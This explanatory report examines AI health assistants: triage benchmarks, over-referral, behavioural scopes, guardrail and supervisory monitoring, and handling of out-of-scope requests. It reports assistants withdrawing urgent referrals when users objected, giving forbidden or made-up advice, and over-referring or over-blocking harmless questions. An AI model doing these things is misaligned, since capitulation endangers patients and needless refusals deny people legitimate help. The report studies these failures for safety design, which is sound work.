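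General chatbots did fairly well on psychiatric emergencies in a larger test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 invented cases, and they under-rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Each time, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours when the person needed it immediately. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

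The test was easier than real use would be. Each message contained all the relevant facts and was typically more than 550 words long, and few people in a crisis would write that much. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule to hand over only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

Newer models may be better at this. In *ELICITED* (2026), a triage test based on health records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely to badly underestimate a patient's urgency than several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When they did make such errors, they reported lower confidence. If that also happens in live conversations, low confidence could be a useful trigger for bringing in a person.

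### Sending too many people to the doctor

Needless referral was more common than missed referral in several of these tests. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 97% of the wrong answers recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots correctly rated only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 65% of its answers about conditions patients could manage at home, though it never advised going to the emergency department for them.

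In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues asked four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, meaning that self-care or a later appointment would do. Of the models' 908 answers to the full set, 97% advised consulting a professional.

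Some of that advice was conditional, such as seeing a doctor if the pain got worse, which is often right for a minor problem. But GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 usually answered low-urgency questions with an unconditional recommendation to seek care. The models did give more urgent advice for more urgent questions, but from a high starting level.

Community health workers in Bugoye, Uganda, often broke the rule that required the most referrals. Users of AI health assistants who are told to "see a doctor" after every question may also stop listening, and could then ignore a referral they need.

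Often the assistant doesn't yet know enough to refer or reassure the patient, and should ask a question first. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 123 cases in which the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages. The right response at each stage is one of four: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine visit or recommend urgent care. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 34%.

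One of their examples is close to the pill question. In May 2026 they typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5. The reply told the user to sit down and sip water, listed about a dozen signs that should prompt a call to 911, went through possible causes, and only then asked questions. Most of it is sensible, but someone who is dizzy would struggle to find the part that matters. It also mentioned medicines as a possible cause without asking whether the user took any, so the man with the blood pressure pill would have had to make that connection himself.

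The short instruction also changed which mistakes the models made. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without the instruction and the second is with it. "Needless or premature" means the model recommended professional care when it should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

| Model | Missed a need for professional care | Needless or premature referral | Missed a need for urgent care |
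|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 5.5% | 43.1% → 56.9% | 15.7% → 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% → 4.8% | 34.1% → 48.0% | 19.6% → 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% → 17.8% | 61.8% → 35.0% | 15.7% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% → 63.7% | 6.5% → 14.6% | 45.1% → 37.3% |

GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases but sent many people to the doctor too soon, while Gemini Pro made the fewest needless referrals but failed to refer most of the patients who needed care. A developer who compared the models on only one kind of error would overlook the other. Small differences between models mean little, because a limit on answer length may have affected about 9% of the answers and another copy of GPT-5.5 did the grading, but the trade-off between the two kinds of error is too large for either problem to explain.

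### Referrals that the assistant takes back

An assistant can refer someone correctly and then withdraw the referral when the person objects. Mittal and colleagues found this with every model they tried. The Kenyan assistant told a woman who was bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy to get urgent care. When she replied that the bleeding had followed sex and had stopped, it told her that light spotting was usually not a problem. At first, it kept to its referral in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which a user played down the symptoms.

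People may play down a symptom because they are frightened, short of money or unable to miss a day's work, like the families in Uganda and Kenya who didn't complete referrals. A good CHW would ask what is stopping the woman from going and help her find a way. An assistant that agrees with her reassures her that she can stay at home, and she will probably be satisfied, so user ratings won't reveal the mistake.

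After the team revised the Kenyan assistant, it held firm in every such scenario. When the woman said her partner was at work, it suggested asking a neighbour or taking a taxi, which is close to what the CHW would do.

The South African assistant improved less. In one scenario, a child with an ear infection developed signs of meningitis. The parent asked seven times, in different ways, whether it was all right to wait until morning, and each time the revised assistant declined to say that it was. But it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon". It kept to its limit on advice and failed in its duty to refer, so it would have passed a test that checked only the advice limit.

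Some failures in Kenya came from the software around the model rather than from what the model wrote. The software closed conversations when users said thanks, even if an emergency was unresolved. It also returned users to the main menu when it sent their cases to a clinician for review. When one simulated mother then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, her message went to the menu. The rules for triggering an emergency response also left out pregnancy.

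Rewriting the model's instructions didn't fix these faults, so the team changed the software. The software now alerts the clinical team and queues the user for a human operator, while the assistant continues to treat the concern as unresolved. This is a proper handover only if someone is working through the queue.

The Indian assistant had a narrower task. It asked up to three questions and then enrolled the person, excluded them or referred them to a clinician. After revision, it enrolled nobody by mistake. The version built on MedGemma handled English well, so testing only in English would not have shown that it missed important phrases in Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English, such as one meaning that a doctor had told the person to rest.

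### What people do with the answers

Nearly all these tests use written cases or simulated patients, and real people are harder to help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems to handle as if they had happened at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

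| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| People using those models | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. The models had usually mentioned wrong conditions as well, and people weren't good at telling which to believe.

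The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it either more or less carefully than they did. Current models are also much more capable than the ones tested. But CARE-Bench results suggest that newer models still often fail to ask for missing facts, which a community health worker's protocol requires her to ask for.

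Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated ones, which did better than the real people and only weakly predicted their results. This is a reason for caution about the WhatsApp assistants, which were tested only on simulated patients. Google's supervised AMIE study used real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that the supervising doctors never had to stop any of its 100 conversations, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

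A person who chooses "go to hospital" in a study doesn't have to find transport to get there. None of the triage tests measured whether people completed their referrals, so we don't know whether an assistant's correct referral gets more people to a clinic than the paper notes did in Rukungiri.

### AI alongside community health workers

In Ethiopia, CHWs already get help from AI through a clinical supervisor. Last Mile Health, a charity that supports CHW programmes, built a call centre called HEP Assist with the country's health ministry. When a CHW is unsure about a case, she phones a supervisor, who consults an AI tool trained only on the ministry's protocols. The supervisor then talks her through the decision, so none of the tool's answers go to her automatically.

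This could help workers who would otherwise have to wait for their next meeting with a supervisor. By March 2026, more than 650 Ethiopian CHWs had used the service in over 6,700 consultations, and nearly half the calls involved complex clinical reasoning. Last Mile Health reports that the service resolved 90% of them. "Resolved" means that the CHW got the guidance she asked for, so the figure doesn't show whether the guidance was right or the child recovered. The charity says CHWs had been managing only about a third of cases correctly, so measuring that share again would be a better test.

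The next step is to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 CHWs. That would be faster and need fewer supervisors, but it would remove the person who can now catch a bad answer before the CHW acts on it. The 90% figure comes from a service with a supervisor on every call, so it doesn't measure how well the tool will work without one.

Many CHWs already use AI without an official tool. In a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries, cited by Last Mile Health, 80% said they used AI in their daily work. Half had received little or no training in it, and one in six didn't feel confident about when to question or override its recommendations. The survey may have reached better-connected workers than most, but it raises a problem that scopes of practice written for people don't cover. A CHW who isn't allowed to advise on blood pressure pills can now ask a chatbot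 about her client's dizziness and read him the answer.

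## How could a scope be written and enforced for an AI health assistant?

A behavioural scope has to be exact enough that someone can check an AI health assistant's answers against it. A chatbot that a CHW asks about her client's dizziness probably has no list of what it may say about blood pressure pills. Its maker may have told it to be careful with medical questions, but that instruction is too vague to check an answer against. Most of the techniques for writing a more exact scope are already in use for lay health workers, such as conditions on each task, standing orders and permissions graded by evidence.

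### Acts and classes

A scope should list acts rather than topics. A list of topics is hard to enforce because one topic can include acts with very different risks. "Blood pressure medicines", for example, covers explaining that a drug can cause dizziness, reading out the dose in someone's record, and telling them to halve it. The drafter should give each act a verb, an object and any conditions. A reviewer can check a transcript for "explains the common side effects of a medicine the user names", but not for "helps with medicines".

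The drafter then sorts the acts into classes. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose three classes for AI agents, which are systems that can act in other software as well as answer questions. An agent may do some acts alone, may propose others for a person to approve, and may never do the rest, whatever its instructions. In their hospital example, an agent that prepares patients for discharge may read the chart and compare medicine lists alone. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but may not send them to the patient or change standing medication orders. They developed the template with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system.

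An assistant that talks to patients also needs a class for standing orders. Without one, all individual advice, however simple, has to wait for a person.

| Class | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Does it for anyone who asks | Explain a medicine's common side effects |
| Permitted under a standing order | Does it only if every stated condition holds, and records the check | Ask a clinic's patient for a home blood pressure reading |
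| Handed to a person | Collects the facts, drafts an answer for the supervisor, and tells the user who will reply and when | Decide whether someone should stop a medicine |
| Barred | Never does it, even if the user insists | Pose as a clinician |

Danger signs override all four classes. The scope should also require the reply to give urgent advice in its first sentence. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient taking metoprolol for heart disease who reported chest tightness, poor sleep and restless legs, and asked whether it was anxiety. The model listed the symptoms that need urgent care only as a secondary point after discussing anxiety, and clinicians judged this a mistake. A rule that merely required the reply to mention emergency care would have allowed this answer.

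Each act the assistant hands over needs a named supervisor, a response time and a plan for when nobody replies. In the hospital example, the agent stops if chart data is still missing after two hours. Arora and colleagues point out that whether to let a system keep trying is a decision developers often forget to make. A company selling an assistant directly to the public would have to hire nurses or pharmacists, or admit that its "handover" is only advice to ring one. That advice is a referral, so the company should measure how many people follow it.

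Finally, the scope should state what evidence would move an act to another class, and the drafter should decide this before seeing any results. Suppose a group of clinics will let the assistant give a certain answer by itself once pharmacists have approved 300 drafts in a row without a dangerous error. By the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1%. If that is too risky, the clinics could require 3,000 drafts without a dangerous error, which would lower the limit to 0.1%. An act should also be able to move back. Arora and colleagues would retest every boundary whenever the developer upgrades the model.

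### The entry for the blood pressure pill

The example entry below is for an assistant that a clinic gives its patients. The clinic's own clinicians would have to set the medical details and numbers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | An adult who takes a prescribed blood pressure medicine feels dizzy and asks whether to stop it |
| Danger signs | Fainting, chest pain, trouble breathing, weakness on one side, trouble speaking, sudden severe headache, swelling of the face or tongue. Tell the user to call an ambulance, in the first sentence, and alert the duty nurse |
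| Questions | Any danger sign? Which medicine, and has the dose changed? Any other new medicine? Is it worse on standing up? Any vomiting or diarrhoea? Could you be pregnant? When is your next dose? |
| Permitted | Explain that blood pressure medicines can cause dizziness; suggest sitting down during a dizzy spell, standing up slowly and not driving while dizzy |
| Standing order | If the user has a monitor and no danger sign, ask for one reading sitting and one standing |
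| Handed to a person | Whether to take, skip, stop or change any dose |
| Supervisor | Clinic pharmacist, within four hours and before the next dose; after that, the duty doctor. If neither replies, give the out-of-hours number and keep the case open |
| Barred | Say that the dizziness is harmless; take back a referral because the user objects; pose as a clinician |
| Evidence | "Keep taking it and see us this week" moves to a standing order for mild dizziness after 3,000 approved drafts without a dangerous error and a trial that finds no extra falls or emergency visits. It moves back after one serious incident or a change of model |

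The man with the pill has no danger signs. He started the medicine ten days ago, feels dizzy when he gets up, and is due to take his next dose at eight this evening. The assistant might reply: "Blood pressure medicines can cause dizziness. I can't tell you whether to stop yours, but I've asked the clinic's pharmacist, who will answer before eight. Until then, sit down if you feel dizzy and get up slowly." The assistant sends the pharmacist the man's answers, his two readings and a draft reply.

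The deadline matters because, for a dizzy man with a dose due tonight, the standard advice not to stop a medicine without asking amounts to an instruction to take the dose. If his blood pressure is already too low, the dose could make him fall. With the deadline, before the dose is due, a person decides whether he should take it.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

The nearest working precedent is a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, that takes a patient's history but must leave all individualised medical advice to a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, define such advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient, or a tailored recommendation on treatment, lifestyle, tests or referral.

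One part of the system takes the patient's history, asks further questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A separate guardrail agent reads each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times. The team added it because worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one despite its instructions. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor edits both, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

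Patient actors tested AMIE by text on 60 invented cases. They played each case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had taken the history.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
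|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individualised advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Covered the case's red-flag symptoms | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Put the right diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

AMIE kept to the limit about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The doctors found it harder, perhaps because they are used to telling patients what they think. None of the clinicians had trained for this way of working, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform in their own clinics. Google also funded the study and employed nearly all the researchers.

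The first row of the table is less certain because people don't fully agree on what counts as advice, and a single rater judged each conversation. When three medical students labelled 1,309 messages from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was only 80%. In one borderline case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The standing order in the pill entry would settle that case, because it authorises the assistant to ask for readings.

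The model behind the guardrail agent classified 96% of the students' messages correctly, but the labelled conversations averaged 13 messages. If the errors were independent, about four in ten conversations would contain at least one. Some errors would let advice through, and others would cause needless rewrites.

The doctors' review took about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. Editing improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%, but the doctors did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up. They found the editing mentally demanding and wanted more choices, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance. A supervisor may therefore do more good by checking the facts and the urgency than by rewriting a whole note.

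AMIE's limit would need an exception for danger signs in an assistant for home use, because Google's definition of advice includes telling a particular patient to go to hospital.

### AMIE in a clinic

In 2025 a newer version of AMIE talked to 100 real patients of a Boston primary care clinic before their urgent care appointments. Brodeur and colleagues had a doctor watch each conversation live on a shared screen. The doctor could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress, possible clinical harm, or the patient's own request. No doctor stopped a conversation, but three spoke up during one. One checked for a possible emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected the date of an operation.

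This version of AMIE had a wider scope. It showed patients possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, so the study doesn't test whether AMIE can withhold them. These included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of patients. AMIE also wrote treatment plans that neither patients nor clinicians saw. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found AMIE's about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

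No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Two people who passed the screening still wanted help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem. An assistant open to the public would get many such users and have no receptionist to screen them.

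In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the AMIE conversation before the visit. Google is now running a nationwide randomised study with the virtual care company Included Health, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Layers of enforcement

A model can follow a scope only if the scope is in the instructions it reads. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reviewed their own library of 163 instruction files for research agents. The library's general description rules out uses such as diagnosing individual patients, but agents load the files rather than that description, and they could confirm an explicit limit in only 10 of the files. A model may still not follow a limit it has read, as when GPT-4 gave forbidden advice in every emergency.

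A separate checker can catch some of those failures before the user sees them. It can be another language model or a set of fixed rules, and Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, compared the two for mental health chatbots. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled four rules:

- A reply to someone in crisis, or talking about self-harm, must include a crisis line.
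- If the user's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must refer them to a professional.
- No reply may give a dose, or instructions for taking a medicine it names.
- No reply may encourage self-harm or disordered eating.

In the rule-based version, a language model answers factual questions about the exchange, a text search looks for the emergency numbers 988 and 911, and ordinary software applies the rules. In the other version, the same language model reads the rules and gives its own verdict. This second version wrongly called for a crisis line in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When asked only whether a crisis line was present, the model correctly detected it in 54 of those 55. Since the errors were mostly in applying the rule, there is good reason to leave that step to ordinary software.

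Fixed rules also have drawbacks. They raised more false crisis alarms than the model's own verdicts did (48% against 28%). After the team revised the rules and the questions, the system blocked 16% of replies to borderline but probably harmless health questions, up from 6%. Much of this over-refusal came from a default of assuming the more dangerous possibility whenever a fact is uncertain. The clinicians kept this default after seeing the figures.

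A checker also needs a rule for what happens when a draft keeps failing. The system described in *CareGuardAI* (2026) passes the case to a fallback or a person after a set number of attempts. For the pill question, the fallback could be a fixed message with the pharmacist's number.

Before release, the developer can turn each entry in the scope into tests. Simulated users could ask about the pill plainly, ask on a parent's behalf, demand a yes or no, or mention fainting only in their last message. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) offers a way to score such conversations. Its simulated users were assigned levels of suicide risk, and some were frank while others held back. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved.

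After release, someone has to read real conversations. Included Health gave an assistant built on GPT-4 to half its patients in the summer of 2025, and the company's clinicians read every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports that the system sorted 80% of questions correctly into standard, high-risk and emergency. Its guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, though the company says those patients still got accurate guidance. The system also sent 65% fewer standard-risk questions straight to staff. These are the company's own figures, but few developers have published anything as detailed.

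A service with millions of users has to rely on samples and automated graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs, version tracking and regular re-validation for such graders. The US health research agency ARPA-H wants to build a "supervisory agent" that monitors other clinical AI systems in use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich, the programme's manager, expects it to be harder to build than the heart-disease agent it would first supervise. A supervisory agent could read every conversation, but it might miss the same problems the assistant misses, so people would still have to check its work.

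Logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app, so the developer also needs incident reports from users, supervisors and the clinics that receive referrals. Duke-Margolis (2026) notes that a patient safety event usually includes anything that could have caused harm, and that recent guidance on AI in health care also counts near misses. By that standard, an assistant that tells someone to halve a dose has caused a reportable event even if the person ignores the advice.

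Someone outside the company should be able to act on these reports. The developer should be penalized if the assistant exceeds its scope, and the clinic should be penalized if the promised pharmacist isn't available. The mildest sanction is to bar the assistant from performing one act everywhere until the developer fixes the problem. This disrupts users less than a shutdown, which a regulator could reserve for repeated or hidden breaches. Utah's staged review of prescription renewals comes close to this, but most consumer assistants face nothing similar.

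Hospitals and insurers can write the scope into a contract without waiting for a regulator, and refuse to pay for an assistant that breaks it. The PatientAI Collaborative has published a standard with questions that help health organisations judge a patient-facing AI, according to TechTarget.

### A million conversations

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with an assistant, and 1% contain a danger sign. The assistant refers 90% of the people with a danger sign (a sensitivity of 90%) and 5% of the people without one (a specificity of 95%).

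| | Danger sign | No danger sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred urgently | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not referred | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the referrals are justified, because danger signs are rare and 5% of the 990,000 people without them is 49,500 mistaken referrals. If half of the people rightly referred go, 4,500 reach care. Another 4,500 get the right advice but stay at home, and 1,000 people with danger signs are never referred.

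Better detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when the messages they look for are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that detected messages about suicide with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. In the test, 87.5% of its alarms were right, but about one in seven messages concerned suicide. If only 1% did, about 31% of the alarms would be right.

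A developer can reduce the 1,000 misses by lowering the threshold for referral. If this raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 90%, the assistant catches 500 more danger signs but makes 49,500 more needless referrals, or 99 for each extra catch. If half of those referred still seek care, 250 more people with danger signs reach it. But if the false alarms make people trust the assistant less, and the share who seek care falls from 50% to 47%, the gain disappears.

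Helping people act on referrals would do more. The assistant could ask whether they can get to care and check later that they went. If 60% of those rightly referred went instead of 50%, 900 more people would reach care, with no additional false alarms.

*CLARITY* (2025) describes a triage assistant that uses a high threshold for detecting emergencies, to limit false alarms. Its detector flagged only 2% of the conversations without an emergency, but the published figures imply that it caught only about half of the emergencies. At those rates, the invented assistant would make 19,800 needless referrals and miss 5,000 danger signs. Those error rates may be tolerable if a nurse reads every conversation anyway, but not if the user is alone at home.

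A follow-up question could reduce needless referrals without missing many more real cases. The assistant would keep the original threshold but ask one more question before referring anyone whose danger sign is in doubt. If the answers cleared 80% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 2% of the real cases, needless referrals would fall from 49,500 to 9,900. The assistant would still refer 8,820 of the people who need it, and nearly half of its referrals would be justified. Anyone who clearly reports a danger sign, such as chest pain with a faint, should get the urgent advice without a further question.

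Auditors have a similar problem finding the misses. In a random 1% audit, they would read 10,000 conversations to find about 10 of the 1,000 misses, which would take 500 hours at three minutes per conversation. Targeted review would find far more. Suppose a second detector screens the 941,500 conversations that did not lead to a referral, and flags 80% of the misses and 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then read about 10,200 conversations, including 800 misses. They could also start with conversations in which the user argued against a referral or came back later feeling worse.

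The company behind Ash, a mental health chatbot, has done something similar with real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used a language model to screen 20,000 of them for possible suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians read the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those, and the other three involved self-harm.

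Targeted review can't find risks that both detectors miss, so the team also drew 600 conversations at random. Clinicians found a risk in six. The language model had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. Six cases are too few to establish how reliable the detector is, because one that missed nearly half of such conversations could still catch six in a row by luck. The random 1% audit in the invented example would contain about 100 danger signs, enough to measure the assistant's sensitivity to within about six percentage points.

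## What should happen when it is unclear whether a request is within scope?

Even with a carefully written behavioural scope, some users will ask for things that fall between two entries or under none. Lay health workers have the same problem, and some have a general rule for it. Health Complaints Commissioner Tasmania's *Code of Conduct for Unregistered Health Care Workers (Tas)* prohibits workers from providing types of care outside their experience or training.

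Some lay health workers work out the limits of their role with a manager. *Exploring the Role of Peer Health Navigators in the Australian Health System* (2025), by Cvetanovska, Said and Jessup, reports interviews with managers of peer health navigators, who help people from their own communities use health services. One manager had a diagram of what peer workers do and don't do. Another held a 15-minute debrief after every shift and reminded navigators when they had overstepped.

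An AI health assistant can't use Tasmania's rule as it stands, because a language model's training covers nearly every disease, so the rule would exclude very little. A debrief would help only later users. The assistant therefore needs instructions in advance for each kind of doubt about whether a request is within scope.

### Information or advice?

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on when a product built on a language model becomes a medical device. Companies, clinicians, regulators, academics and patient representatives took part. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* presents their views, which are not the agency's policy.

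The delegates discussed two real products. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and wants it to explain users' blood test results. TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinician's notes, and the company needs to know when note-taking becomes help with a diagnosis.

Several of the delegates' examples turn on a small change in the wording or the listener.

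| Less likely to be medical | More likely to be medical | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Telling anyone to walk 10,000 steps a day | Telling a patient on obesity medicine the same thing | The listener |
| "You may have this disease" | "You have this disease" | The certainty |
| Saying that a user has low iron | Saying that the user is anaemic | The name of a condition |
| Explaining what a blood test measures | Interpreting a user's own results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition | The use of personal data |

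The delegates did not settle all of these. They used the iron example to show that the current rules don't make clear what counts as "direct diagnosis", and they asked the MHRA for thresholds and flowcharts.

In the walking example, an assistant needs information about the user to determine which rule applies. For someone on obesity medicine, exercise is part of the treatment. But a coach that treated all advice about walking as medical would have to refuse it to many of the people who would benefit most. A scope could permit the advice for everyone and require a handover only for users who report a problem such as chest pain or a recent operation.

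The difference between "may have" and "have" is the weakest of the four. The delegates thought "may" leaves the decision to the user. Yet the MHRA explains in the same document that an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the product is for lay people. "You may have anaemia" comes close to that. A developer could also add "may" to every reply without making any of them safer, and a worried user would probably act on either version.

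Anaemia means too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Lack of iron is only one cause, and a person can have low iron without being anaemic, so an assistant that calls a user anaemic because her iron is low may be wrong. If her haemoglobin is also below the laboratory's range, avoiding the word "anaemia" helps her little, since she can easily look it up. Suggesting iron tablets is riskier, because they may correct the blood test while the cause, which could be bleeding in the bowel, goes unnoticed.

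When an assistant is unsure whether interpreting a test result is within its scope, it could state the result and the laboratory's reference range, explain in general terms what the test measures, and leave the cause and treatment to a clinician. The user would then have to wait, often for a reassuring answer. An assistant that explained everything would avoid this delay but would sometimes be wrong about the cause.

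Delegates agreed that when a product gives definitive medical information, a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" doesn't resolve the doubt, and neither does the maker's stated intent. They thought regulators should look at what the product does and the risks it poses. This would be a considerable change, because the law still starts from the maker's intended purpose. Instead of disclaimers, delegates wanted technical limits, such as restricting replies to predefined uses or turning off diagnostic answers in tools not meant for clinical use.

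### An emergency before help comes

Suppose someone writes that a friend has taken opioids and is barely breathing. The assistant isn't allowed to direct treatment, but the ambulance may take ten minutes.

Lay health workers get some preparation for acting before other help is available. Awadalla and colleagues list crisis response and overdose prevention among the core training subjects for peer specialists, who are otherwise not allowed to treat anyone. Similarly, a community health worker may give a child a malaria suppository before the journey to hospital, using one drug chosen in advance.

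The assistant could tell the user only to call an ambulance. This is within almost any scope, but the friend may suffer brain damage before the crew arrives. It could work out its own instructions, but this is risky, since one of the older models that Weissman and colleagues tested suggested aspirin for an opioid overdose. Or it could follow a short script approved by emergency doctors: call the ambulance, put the phone on speaker, give naloxone if there is any, and do what the dispatcher says. The assistant should stop giving instructions once a dispatcher is on the line, because a second set would make things worse.

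The script should include only actions that do little harm if the user has misjudged the situation. It can include giving naloxone, which does almost nothing to someone who hasn't taken opioids. It should leave out giving insulin to a person with diabetes who has collapsed, because insulin could kill them if their blood sugar is already low.

People disagree about whether even scripted first-aid instructions exceed an assistant's scope. Weissman and colleagues counted such instructions as device-like output, so a cautious company could decide that its assistant should say only "call an ambulance". That would protect the company more than the friend. A regulator could settle this by publishing a list of first-aid instructions that any assistant may give.

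### A referral the user won't or can't follow

Peer support gives people a lot of room to refuse. CMHA Waterloo Wellington (2026), a branch of the Canadian Mental Health Association, says that everyone is entitled to "the dignity of risk" that comes with making choices, and that peer supporters should encourage informed choices. The conduct rules in the State of Oregon's *Oregon Administrative Rules* also require the state's traditional health workers, who include CHWs and peer specialists, to support self-determination.

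An adult who understands the danger and still declines a referral has made a choice. The assistant can explain the reason for the referral once more, ask what would change their mind, and list the signs that mean they should get care immediately. It should not withdraw the referral, which is what the Kenyan assistant did with the woman who was bleeding in pregnancy. It also should not repeat the referral in every message, because the user may close the app.

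If someone can't follow a referral because they can't pay or have no transport, the assistant should look for a cheaper clinic, a lift or a phone appointment before it treats the referral as refused. Treating the obstacle as their decision would leave them without care. When a parent declines on behalf of a sick child, the assistant should press harder and bring in a person sooner, because the child bears the risk.

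If nothing else works, the assistant needs a fallback like WHO's for newborns, which the health worker may use only after offering hospital care. Without that condition, people who could have had the better option might choose the weaker one.

In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration put a similar problem to its advisers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). A patient with major depression keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software that provides it. The software may be better than nothing for him, but the hypothetical product's label covers all adults "not currently engaged in therapy", including people who have never been offered therapy. A label modelled on WHO's rule would require the prescriber to offer a therapist first, and again later.

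That wouldn't show whether the software helps, because the software might prepare the patient to see a therapist or give him a reason never to see one. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people who have already refused therapy.

### Several conditions at once

A woman with heart failure has had diarrhoea since morning and asks an AI health assistant how much she should drink. Its scope allows it to tell people with diarrhoea to drink plenty and to remind people with heart failure of the fluid limit their clinic has set. But drinking plenty could overload her heart, and keeping to the limit could leave her dehydrated.

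The CHW's protocol for sick children covers only a few illnesses, so it can include rules for combinations of them. If an assistant's scope covers 20 conditions, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, so no clinic will write a rule for each.

Answering each part separately is easiest for the developer but worst for this woman. It also causes less serious problems. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a chatbot's suggestions didn't suit a participant whose health limited their mobility, because the chatbot hadn't first asked about their circumstances.

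The assistant could instead hand over everyone with more than one condition. This would be safer, but it would exclude many older people and others who use health services most. Some of them value this kind of help. In *The Impact of a Health Coaching App on the Subjective Well-Being*, a study of people with several conditions, one participant said it "almost feels like somebody's looking out for you" outside a purely medical setting.

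As a workable compromise, the assistant can ask about other conditions and medicines before applying a general rule to someone's case, and combine only rules that clinicians have checked together. It would refer anything else to a nurse or pharmacist. The clinic can check the most common pairs of rules first, since a few pairs will probably account for most questions.

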